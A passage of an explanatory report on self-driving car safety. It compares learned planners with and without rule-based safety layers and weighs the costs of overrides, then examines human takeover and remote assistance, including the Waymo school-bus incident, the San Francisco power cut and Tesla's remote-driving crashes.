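| Hard | Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |

With more realistic traffic, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed still led on random scenes but fell well behind on hard ones. The hard-scene result may exaggerate its weakness, because the hard set was made from scenes it had handled badly. The new traffic could also favour learned planners, if networks trained on similar recordings can easily predict each other's behaviour.

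The old rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, still performs surprisingly well on the original test. It averages 84.5 across six nuPlan settings, against 85.6 for the planner introduced in *ExecDiffuser* (2026). But it depends heavily on having at least rough forecasts of where others are going. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), its score falls from 92.8 to 41.1 without forecasts. Perfect forecasts raise it only to 93.8, so rough ones work nearly as well in these scenes.

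### One network, with and without rules

PDM-Closed replaces the network altogether, so comparing the same network with and without rules is a better test of whether an override still helps a strong network. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) collected scores for several planners on Val14.

| Planner | Other cars replay the recording | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 82.4 |
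| Diffusion Planner with rules | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| FlowDrive | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| FlowDrive with rules | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| GIGAFLOW (no rules) | not reported | 93.8 |
| Mosaic (FlowDrive, PDM-Closed and a shared check) | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Rules still helped both networks, by about 4 points with replayed traffic and 8 to 11 with reactive traffic. They helped the stronger network, FlowDrive, a little less. *CoPlanner* (2025) also found that adding rule-based refinement to another learned planner consistently improved the results. Some of the gain in reactive traffic may again come from rules that suit the simulated cars.

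GIGAFLOW is the main evidence that a network may need much less help. It learned by reinforcement, driving among copies of itself in simulation, and never trained on nuPlan's recordings. It scored higher than PDM-Closed and both networks with added rules, and 0.4 points below Mosaic. Le Large and colleagues don't report its score with rules added, so their results don't show whether rules would still catch any of its mistakes.

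Those comparisons mix two effects, because the added rules can both reject bad plans and choose the best of the rest. Le Large and colleagues separated these effects with Mosaic, which takes one plan from the version of FlowDrive with rules and one from PDM-Closed. Mosaic rejects any plan that it predicts would cause a collision within two seconds. If both plans pass, it chooses the better one, and if both fail, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

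Mosaic caused 40 collisions in the 1,118 scenes with the check off and 16 with it on. Le Large and colleagues judged that no planner could have avoided ten of the 16, for instance because the scene began an instant before the impact. In two more, the other road user was really at fault. The remaining four came from bad forecasts or noisy perception data.

The number of collisions also depended on how strict the collision check was. Each planner originally had its own check, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard as Mosaic's. Replacing those checks with Mosaic's reduced the collisions each planner caused from 25 to 15 for FlowDrive and 17 for PDM-Closed.

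The check's drawbacks in this test were small. Excluding scenes that scored zero, the average score fell from about 96.1 without the check to 95.6 with it. Mosaic made an emergency stop in 197 of 166,806 time steps, or 0.12%. That is at most eight stops for each collision avoided, and probably far fewer, since a stop usually lasts several steps.

Having a second planner also made emergency stops rarer. At least one of the two plans failed the check in 0.70% of steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so when one failed, the car could usually follow the other. This supports Aurora's choice to compare many plans instead of checking one and braking if it fails.

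A collision count means little without a measure of progress, because a layer can also cut collisions by holding the car back. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that adjusts a network's plans. On 220 simulated routes with VAD, an end-to-end network from 2023, the layer cut collisions from 117 to 97, and the car also completed more of each route. On 36 of the routes, the researchers removed the part of the layer that rewards progress. Collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the car completed only 58% of the average route instead of 75%, and its overall driving score dropped by 10 points.

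### When the rules share the network's perception

nuPlan gives every planner a list of road users taken from the recordings, so a planner and the layer checking it can't both miss a pedestrian that is on the list. SafetyNet's simulation had the same limitation, because it treated the recorded perception as the truth. Neither test says much about common-cause failures.

Look's experiment comes closer. It used HUGSIM, a simulator that produces camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds other cars that stand still, approach the self-driving car, cross its path or steer at it. UniAD, an end-to-end network from 2023, processed the images in every run. Look replaced only UniAD's learned planner, testing 16 hand-written planners in its place. These planners relied on UniAD's detections and had no detailed map.

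Nine of the 16 planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. Caution explains only part of the improvement, because the gain was largest in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed.

Overriding brought no benefit when another car steered at the self-driving car, because the hand-written planner relied on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't include the swerve.

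UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. In 31 of these, the best hand-written planner completed the route, so UniAD's perception was good enough and its planner was at fault. In another 131, the hand-written planner also hit a car. Look could not determine how many of those crashes came from poor perception and how many were unavoidable for any planner. Either way, a fallback like this one would have failed in most of the cases where UniAD needed it, far short of the 95% reduction in SafetyNet's simulation.

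UniAD is also easy to beat by now. A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than any of the hand-written planners. But Look did not test a hand-written planner on WA-JEPA's perception, so it is unclear whether rules would improve that system too.

### Rules as training signals

Engineers can also train the network to follow a rule before the car drives. Nvidia's *End-to-End Driving at Scale with Hydra-MDP* describes a 2024 network trained this way. For each recorded scene, a simulator scored possible trajectories with rule-based measures, such as whether the car would hit something or leave the road. The network learned to predict these scores from its sensor data while also learning from human drivers. When it drives, it uses its predictions to choose a trajectory, without needing a hand-written rule to check the result.

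In training, the rule can use the recording of what happened next, but a safety layer in a moving car has only a forecast, which may be wrong about whether a cyclist will turn. Nvidia also shares Elluswamy's complaint that a separate step after the network loses information about the scene.

The drawback is that the network learns the rule only approximately. The version of Hydra-MDP that won a driving competition at a 2024 computer-vision conference had been trained on the rule of staying within the drivable area, yet it scored 98.2% on that rule, breaking it in about one scene in 55. A check in the car could have rejected those plans if it had accurate information about where the road was.

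Some developers use rules both in training and at run time. In *DiffVLA++*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network at the supplier Bosch to predict eight rule-based scores for each of 8,192 possible trajectories. At run time, their system first discards any trajectory that appears to leave the drivable area in the front camera's image. Even with this filter, the system's drivable-area score was 95.3% in the second stage of a 2025 competition. The filter can also be wrong, because it relies on another neural network to identify the drivable area in the image. Gao and colleagues didn't test the system without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

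Rules can also be built in through reinforcement learning. According to *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), the planner Plan-R1 is trained with rewards for obeying rules. The paper's own method improves a planner by training it further on its failures. *Learning from Mistakes* excludes planners that rely heavily on rules at run time because it measures what the network itself has learned. That is reasonable, but it leaves open the more practical question of whether rules work better in training or at run time. None of these studies tests this directly by training one network on a set of rules, applying the same rules at run time to an otherwise identical network, and comparing the two.

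For now, training on rules and checking plans against them at run time look complementary. Training should make dangerous plans rarer, and the check can catch some of those that remain.

### Training with the filter switched on

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, training a network with a safety filter on does not reduce its performance in the long run, though engineers often worry that it will.

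A state is safe if the car can avoid failure forever from there, and an action is safe if every possible outcome leaves the car in a safe state. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. Suppose a policy learns by reinforcement with this filter always on.

If a policy takes only safe actions, the filter never changes them, so the policy gets the same score with or without the filter. The best score with the filter is therefore at least as high as the best safe policy's score. It can't be higher, because the car carries out only safe actions, whatever the network outputs, so the two scores are equal. If training brings the policy within a small amount ε of the best filtered score, the policy and filter together are also within ε of the best safe policy's score.

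The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The filter is perfect, so it misses no unsafe action and blocks no safe one.
- Safe states exist, and every training run starts in one.
- The environment and the rewards follow fixed rules that don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The policy drives with the same filter that it trained with.

A car on a public road can't fully meet these conditions. For example, a policy trained with a filter that forbids crossing a solid line can learn to wait behind the stalled truck, but it will never learn to go round it. The theorem no longer applies because the filter has blocked a safe action.

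The definition of safety is also very strict. An oncoming driver can nearly always swerve across the line, so on an ordinary two-lane road there may be no action that is safe under every possible outcome. RSS avoids this problem by guaranteeing only that the car won't cause a crash.

Oh and colleagues used a simulated robot car to test filters that override unsafe actions. The robot had to reach a goal or follow a circle without touching walls or pillars. One filter simulated a recovery manoeuvre before allowing each action. The robot never broke a safety limit while training with this filter, and it eventually performed as well as or better than robots trained without one. Another filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without it. The simulated robot is always safe once it stops, but a car that stops on a motorway may not be.

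In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) also kept the filter on during both training and use, for a simulated car that drifts round bends. Their filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the car on the track.

Many driving networks learn from recordings of people driving without a safety filter, and engineers add one later. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with robot arms rather than cars. Without a filter, the policies succeeded in 91% of attempts across three simulated tasks but gave no protection against hitting a moving object. A barrier-function filter that pushed the arm away from the object cut the success rate to 4%.

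Römer and colleagues' own filter only slows or stops the arm along the path the policy had already chosen, and it kept the success rate at about 70%. This is probably because braking keeps the arm on the policy's path, while a push moves it to positions missing from the training data. The same reasoning favours braking over swerving when a layer overrides a car, but braking a car has its own risks because another vehicle may be following.

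### How many safe actions a filter refuses

Engineers can make almost any filter miss fewer dangers by having it refuse more often. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the drawback of this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a ball that rolls through a simulated maze with a block in a random place. For each proposed push, a learned filter predicted whether the ball would touch a wall or the block.

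The experiment used three filters, each set to accept about 2% of the dangerous pushes. The first used the planner's internal description of the scene. The second used a similar description that the network had also learned to use for predicting danger. The third used a separate network trained only on examples of safe and dangerous pushes.

| What the filter used | Safe pushes refused | Block dangers accepted | Goals reached |
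|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's description | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Planner's description, also trained on danger | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of runs ended with it touching a wall or the block. The separate network cut those contacts to about 7% without reducing goals reached.

The planner's description left out the block, even though the block was visible in the images. If two scenes differ only in the block's position and have the same description, the filter must refuse the push in both or allow it in both. To measure this problem, Mootz and colleagues sorted similar situations and pushes into groups. A filter that makes one decision per group can avoid a dangerous push only by also refusing every safe push in its group. With the planner's description, about 96% of safe pushes shared a group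 with a dangerous one, compared with about 45% with the separate network. The real filters could make finer distinctions than these groups allow, so they refused far fewer safe pushes.

All three filters missed about 2% of dangers overall, but the one using the planner's description missed 15% of those caused by the block. Likewise, a driving layer that catches 98% of dangerous plans could still miss many of one kind, such as plans that ignore a pedestrian beside a van.

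These figures come from one maze and one network, and the pushes were random, so they can't be used to estimate how often a car's safety layer would block a good plan. They do support giving the safety layer its own perception.

Engineers can vary a filter's caution with the situation. The racing filter that Borquez and Fisac tested becomes more cautious when the policy's sensor data looks unfamiliar. To detect this, a separate network compresses each lidar scan and tries to rebuild it, and a poor copy suggests that the policy had little similar data in training. On normal grip, the car took 30.2 seconds a lap with this filter, about as fast as with the permissive one.

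Laps with any of the filters were much slower than the 23.6 seconds that the policy averaged on laps it completed alone. But the policy alone crashed on most laps, and the ones it completed may have been on easier tracks, so the gap isn't a fair measure of how much the filters slow the car. The approach also helps only if the policy is more likely to make mistakes in unfamiliar places, because it applies the permissive filter in familiar ones, even if the network is confidently running a red light.

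### When an override is worth its cost

Suppose one of a car's plans in 100,000 would cause a crash. The safety layer catches 95% of these plans, and it wrongly rejects 0.1% of the safe ones. These numbers are made up, but the same calculation works with real ones.

Of 10 million plans, 100 would cause a crash. The layer rejects 95 of them, along with about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 safe plans. So only 95 of its roughly 10,095 overrides, or 0.94%, are warranted.

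The layer prevents 95 crashes at the price of 10,000 false overrides, so it pays if a crash is more than about 105 times as bad as a false override. In general, the break-even ratio is

*f*(1 − *p*)/(*c*·*p*)

where *p* is the share of plans that would cause a crash, *c* is the share of those that the layer catches, and *f* is the share of safe plans that it rejects.

A moment of needless braking is normally far less harmful than a crash, but if one in 105 false overrides led to an equally bad crash, the layer would cause as many crashes as it prevented.

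| What changes | Crash must be worse than a false override by |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 105 times |
| The policy makes a tenth as many dangerous plans | 1,053 times |
| The layer rejects a tenth as many safe plans | 11 times |
| The layer catches 99% of dangerous plans instead of 95% | 101 times |
| The layer catches only 50%, because it shares the policy's blind spots | 200 times |

The ratio depends mostly on how often the policy produces dangerous plans and how often the layer wrongly flags safe plans as dangerous. Catching a few more dangerous plans hardly changes it. The calculation assumes that the fallback always prevents the crash. If the fallback works only half the time, the ratio doubles to 211.

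Engineers tuning a layer also need to weigh the effects of each change separately. Suppose they make the layer stricter, so that it catches 99% of dangerous plans but rejects 0.2% of safe ones. The layer as a whole is still worth using if a crash is at least 202 times as bad as a false override. But the change prevents only 4 more crashes and adds about 10,000 false overrides, so it is worth making only if a crash is at least 2,500 times as bad.

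A filter that adjusts its caution can do better because dangerous plans aren't spread evenly. Suppose half of them occur in the 1% of situations that are unfamiliar to the policy. One plan in 2,000 is then dangerous in those situations, and the break-even ratio is only about 2, compared with about 208 in all others. In that case, it makes sense for the filter to be strict in unfamiliar situations and lenient elsewhere, if the car can tell them apart.

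The meaning of a false-override rate also depends on what counts as one plan. A car that makes ten plans a second and wrongly rejects 0.1% of them would have a false override every 100 seconds on average, which passengers would not tolerate. Either the rate per plan must be far lower than 0.1%, or a "plan" must mean a whole manoeuvre, such as a lane change.

This is also why benchmark results don't carry over directly to the road. Without its check, Mosaic caused a collision in about one scene in 28. When danger is that common, a large share of overrides will be warranted. A robotaxi may drive for months between crashes, so nearly all the plans the same check judged would be safe.

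## What happens when a person overrules the car?

A person can overrule a network in response to something no engineer wrote a rule for, such as a wave from a police officer. But people, like safety layers, also miss dangers and interrupt safe plans, and they react much more slowly than safety layers do. How much these weaknesses matter depends on the person's job. A driver or safety monitor in the car has to notice the danger, often without a warning. A remote assistant answers a question, usually about a car that has stopped or slowed down. A remote driver takes over the steering and pedals through a video link.

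### The driver with nothing to do

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving*. Drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. A car at 110 km/h travels 82 metres in that time.

Some people take far longer than average to take over from the car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers take back control in a simulator when nothing urgent was happening. The quickest needed about 2 seconds and the slowest nearly 26. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were watching the road and 6.1 for those reading a magazine. Some drivers may have been in no hurry.

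The car prompted those drivers to take over, but someone supervising Tesla's Full Self-Driving may get no prompt, because a network about to run a red light may have detected nothing wrong. The driver has to recognize the mistake, which can look just like normal driving at first.

A car that normally brakes at 2 m/s² and is approaching a red light at 50 km/h starts braking 48 metres before the line. At 6 m/s², the hardest it can brake on this road, it can still stop from 16 metres. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake as usual therefore has only 32 metres, or about 2.3 seconds, to realise that it won't and press the pedal. A driver who brakes earlier is safer, but will often interrupt a car that was about to stop anyway. An engineer setting the threshold at which a safety layer intervenes faces the same trade-off.

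Drivers also learn not to expect mistakes from a car that rarely makes them. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable system on a test track for half an hour. The car ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits or reminded them to pay attention. They saw the object but didn't realise in time that they had to act.

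This problem gets worse as the network improves. If a network makes one dangerous mistake every 20,000 km, someone who drives 15,000 km a year will have to correct one only about every 16 months. Professional safety drivers drive more, but they get bored too. The operator in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had been looking at her phone.

People do much better when the mistake is obvious and easy to correct. Tesla drivers who experienced phantom braking usually pressed the accelerator, and NHTSA found no collisions.

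Little public evidence exists on professional safety monitors. The newsletter Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) counted 19 crashes of Tesla robotaxis with monitors aboard and 24 without, up to September 2026. The cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles, but without the mileage of the monitored cars, these counts can't show whether the monitors helped. Other drivers also caused many of the crashes.

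### Answering the car's questions

Remote assistance avoids much of the attention problem, because the worker doesn't have to watch for danger. Waymo's cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous, and the company's software passes it to an available worker certified for that kind of question. The worker may check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The worker replies within seconds and then moves on to another car.

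The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes a case in which a worker suggested a path but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Other companies describe similar arrangements. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely. If nobody replies, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

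Remote assistance doesn't depend much on a fast connection. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. The worker needs far longer than that to look at the scene and answer, and Waymo says the car's requests are not designed to help it avoid collisions in real time.

On 12 January 2026, a worker's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account:

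1. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars driven by people passed the bus in the lane next to it.
4. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
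5. Another human driver passed the bus, going the same way as the Waymo car.
6. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed.

Nobody crashed, and five of the six vehicles that broke the law had human drivers. But the Waymo car had been right to stop, and the safe plan was to wait, so the worker's answer led to a false override.

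The NTSB is still investigating the cause. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the worker had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems a likely explanation, since the worker was in Michigan and Waymo's usual delay from there is a fraction of a second. The worker may have misread the image or the question, or pressed the wrong button.

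The Senate office makes a stronger point when it says that the incident casts doubt on companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and wait if a cyclist is in the way, but it has much more difficulty checking the answer to a question that it sent because those sensors left the matter unclear. If the software accepts "No" as a fact, a rule against passing a school bus with active signals no longer applies, and the car can go even though the rule is working correctly.

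The car doesn't have to treat the answer as final. Suppose its software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and workers answer this kind of question wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't explained how its software combined the worker's answer with its own evidence. But if the figure is anywhere near 16%, the car should keep waiting or send the question to a second worker, because driving on could kill a child and waiting would delay the car by perhaps a minute.

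Waymo had already issued a software recall over cars passing school buses the month before the bus incident. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing whether the update was adequate.

### Driving from another city

Waymo says it has never used remote driving on public roads. It has built a tool that lets a worker move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, but has used it only in training. Aurora, May Mobility and Motional say their staff can't drive the vehicles remotely.

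Tesla allows remote workers to drive its cars as a last resort. According to its letter to Senator Markey, a remote worker can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote worker was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the first three, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) adds the two from August.

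| Date and place | Why or where the worker was driving | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car was stuck in a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
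| August 2026, Dallas | The car was between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The car was in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | About 1 mph |

The last three crashes damaged property but injured nobody. The first two happened with a safety monitor and no passengers in the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The monitors had asked for help before the crashes.

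Delay could have contributed to the faster crashes. If half a second passes between something appearing in front of the car and the remote worker's command reaching it, not counting the worker's reaction time, a car at 9 mph travels 2 metres. It travels another 4 metres if the worker takes a second to react. At 1 mph, the car moves only 22 centimetres in that half second. That could still matter in a narrow alley, but a poor view of the car's corners seems at least as likely a cause. Tesla gave Senator Markey's office no figures for its delay.

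Tesla's crash reports can't show how often remote takeovers end in a collision, because companies file these reports only after a crash. Lambert stresses that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but that would be true however good the remote drivers were. Tesla hasn't published how many times its staff have driven cars remotely, which is needed to work out the crash rate. Five crashes would be a rate of 10% if they had done it 50 times, but 0.1% if they had done it 5,000 times.

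The comparison with other companies has a similar weakness. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, but neither company's staff drive its cars remotely on public roads. Their approach avoids this kind of crash but sometimes leaves a car stranded until somebody arrives. Tesla's remote drivers also face unusually difficult situations, since they take over only after other options have failed. Touching a dumpster at walking pace may well be better than blocking an alley for an hour, but mounting a kerb at 8 mph is much harder to excuse, because a pedestrian could have been standing there.

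### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but sometimes a car first requested confirmation from a remote worker and waited at the junction for the answer.

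This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the first signals went dark at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble at first. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, since Waymo's count can also include cars held up by ordinary traffic.

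A simple queue shows why the system failed so suddenly. If 20 workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 40 a minute. In this example, 10 requests arrive each minute on an ordinary day, so a worker is nearly always free. Because the cars run into trouble for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van in one street and a fallen branch in another, 40 requests will almost never arrive in the same minute by chance.

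A power cut can cause hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason. If requests rise to 50 a minute and workers can handle only 40, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait seven and a half minutes. A 20% shortfall in capacity has raised the delay from almost nothing to far longer than people will tolerate at a junction.

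The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall to 30 a minute, the workers reduce the backlog by 10 cars a minute and need another half hour to clear it. San Francisco received most of its reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

On real streets, waiting cars can cause more delay. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. If workers answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car that is stuck behind another Waymo still waiting for an answer. By the time the car in front moves, the answer for the one behind may be out of date. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make the delays keep growing, though he was speculating about Waymo's case.

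The stopped cars also got in the way of emergency workers, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its route. Firefighters had to move another Waymo at the electrical substation where the power cut began. The cars blocked public transport in at least seven places, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. So the surge had also overwhelmed the people who were supposed to deal with stopped cars.

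The city acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. But its records include 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. The records probably understate the problem, because staff were too busy to write everything down.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and didn't appear to be a software failure in the cars. He is right in that the cars could generally cross a dark junction, but their software made them wait in the road for an answer. Smith says that a car that pauses in a live lane, in a way no human driver would, arguably belongs at Level 3. A Level 4 car is supposed to reach a safe state without anyone's help.

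Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It now marks areas that have lost power so that its cars there send fewer requests, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals rise sharply. In the example above, cutting requests from 50 a minute to 35 would prevent the backlog. With fewer requests, the cars will also cross more dark junctions without confirmation, so Waymo is assuming that the network's judgement there is good enough.

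The power cut also exposes a weakness in the break-even calculation for safety layers, which treats every false override as equally harmful. One car that stops unnecessarily for two minutes is a nuisance, but hundreds doing so in the same part of the city can hold up an ambulance. A company that tests its cars one at a time will not find this problem.

At a city hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the company and the city agreed that firefighters and police are doing too much of the work of moving disabled cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

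### How often do people help?

None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned would disclose how often remote staff assist their cars. Waymo says that its rate per mile has fallen materially, but it treats the figures as a trade secret. It also argues that the number of requests would mislead people, because the car resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. That is a fair point about requests, but Waymo could publish how many answers changed what a car did.

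Waymo has said more than the others about staffing. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty. If each request takes 30 seconds and assistants are busy half the time, the cars make one request about every 6 miles. If assistants are busy 5% of the time, the cars make one about every 57 miles. Both rates are consistent with the staffing figures, so the figures can't show how independent the cars are.

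Older figures are no more helpful. A former Waymo remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. For 2020, Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements (occasions when the driving system was switched off) in more than 600,000 miles. The two figures may be counts of different things, and the letter describes the discrepancy as unclear.

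Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share had fallen to about 6% by early 2026. It credits improvements in how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer requests, since requests of other kinds may have grown. But the drop is some evidence that a company can use the answers to these requests to find out what its cars are bad at. Motional also says that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or a near miss.

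Documented cases in which a remote worker prevented an injury are much harder to find, partly because companies mostly use remote assistants to get cars moving again, so the usual benefit is a shorter delay. Successful interventions also leave little record. A wrong "No" about a school bus can lead to a federal investigation, but after a correct "Yes" the car stays where it is, the children get on, and nobody files a report.

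Public evidence therefore makes human overrides look worse than they are. But the companies' secrecy can also make overrides look better by hiding failures. Tesla's reply to Senator Markey in March 2026 listed no crashes involving remote staff, although he had asked about them and two had already happened. The public learned about them in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports.

The companies could settle much of this from their own records. Waymo logs every interaction between a worker and a car. It could take a random sample of requests, have a second worker answer each one without seeing the first answer, and publish how often the two disagree. It could also simulate what the car would have done if no one had answered those requests. It could then estimate how many dangerous plans the workers stopped, how many safe ones they made worse, and how often they only approved what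 the car would have done anyway.

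## What do engineers change after a risky action?

Suppose a self-driving car crosses a solid line to pass a stalled truck, a motorcycle appears from behind the truck, and the rider barely stops in time. To prevent any car in the fleet from repeating this, engineers could add a rule, retrain the network on new examples, change its training reward, mark the street on the map, or keep the cars off such streets.

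### Five ways to prevent a repeat

A rule is the most direct fix. The safety layer could reject any plan to enter the oncoming lane unless the car can see 60 metres along it, roughly the distance that RSS requires for a car and a motorcycle at ordinary city speeds. The rule would apply at every stalled truck in every city as soon as the company installs it, but it would leave the car stuck behind any truck that breaks down near a bend.

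To retrain the network, engineers replace what the car did in the recording with a better action, such as edging out slowly until the road ahead is visible. They add this example and variations on it to the training data and adjust the network's numbers again. If the retraining works, the car may also drive more carefully around parked buses and overgrown hedges, which a rule about trucks wouldn't cover. But nobody can tell by inspecting the network which other situations the retraining has affected, so engineers have to test it.

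Changing the reward affects even more of the car's driving. Suppose the network earns 40 points for the time it saves by passing the truck and loses 1 million for a crash. Passing raises its expected score only if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 25,000. If engineers raise the penalty to 10 million, the chance must be below 1 in 250,000. The network will then stop passing trucks where the risk is 1 in 100,000, as the engineers wanted. It will also give up every other manoeuvre worth 40 points with a similar risk, including merges and turns that nobody had complained about.

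Marking the map is quick, but it only changes how cars behave at that location. An engineer can forbid crossing the line on that block or send cars down another street, but the mark doesn't help with a truck one block away, and it needlessly restricts cars once the truck has gone.

Finally, engineers can shrink the operational design domain to exclude the conditions that caused trouble. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars off faster roads likely to flood. This restriction was apparently too narrow. A month later, Waymo suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

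| Change | Typical time | Where it helps | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Days to weeks | Scenes that match the rule | Cases where breaking the rule was sensible |
| New training examples | Weeks | Similar scenes, to an unknown extent | Any behaviour that depends on the same trained numbers |
| New reward | Weeks or more | Wherever the reward applies | Manoeuvres that were only just worthwhile |
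| Mark on the map | Hours | One place | Little, until the mark is out of date |
| Withdrawal | Hours | All the excluded conditions, whatever the cause | The service itself |

These times are approximate, but Waymo's recalls fit them. The company restricted its cars within a day of the flood, while two software fixes described below took six and eight weeks to reach the whole fleet. A company can also restrict its cars at once and lift the restriction when the slower fix is ready.

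### How a fix can break something else

Retraining can change a car's behaviour in scenes that seem unrelated to the fault. For example, a simple network might have only two trained numbers. It adds 0.3 to a score for waiting if a large stopped vehicle is ahead, and 0.1 if red lights are flashing. The car waits if the score is at least 0.5.

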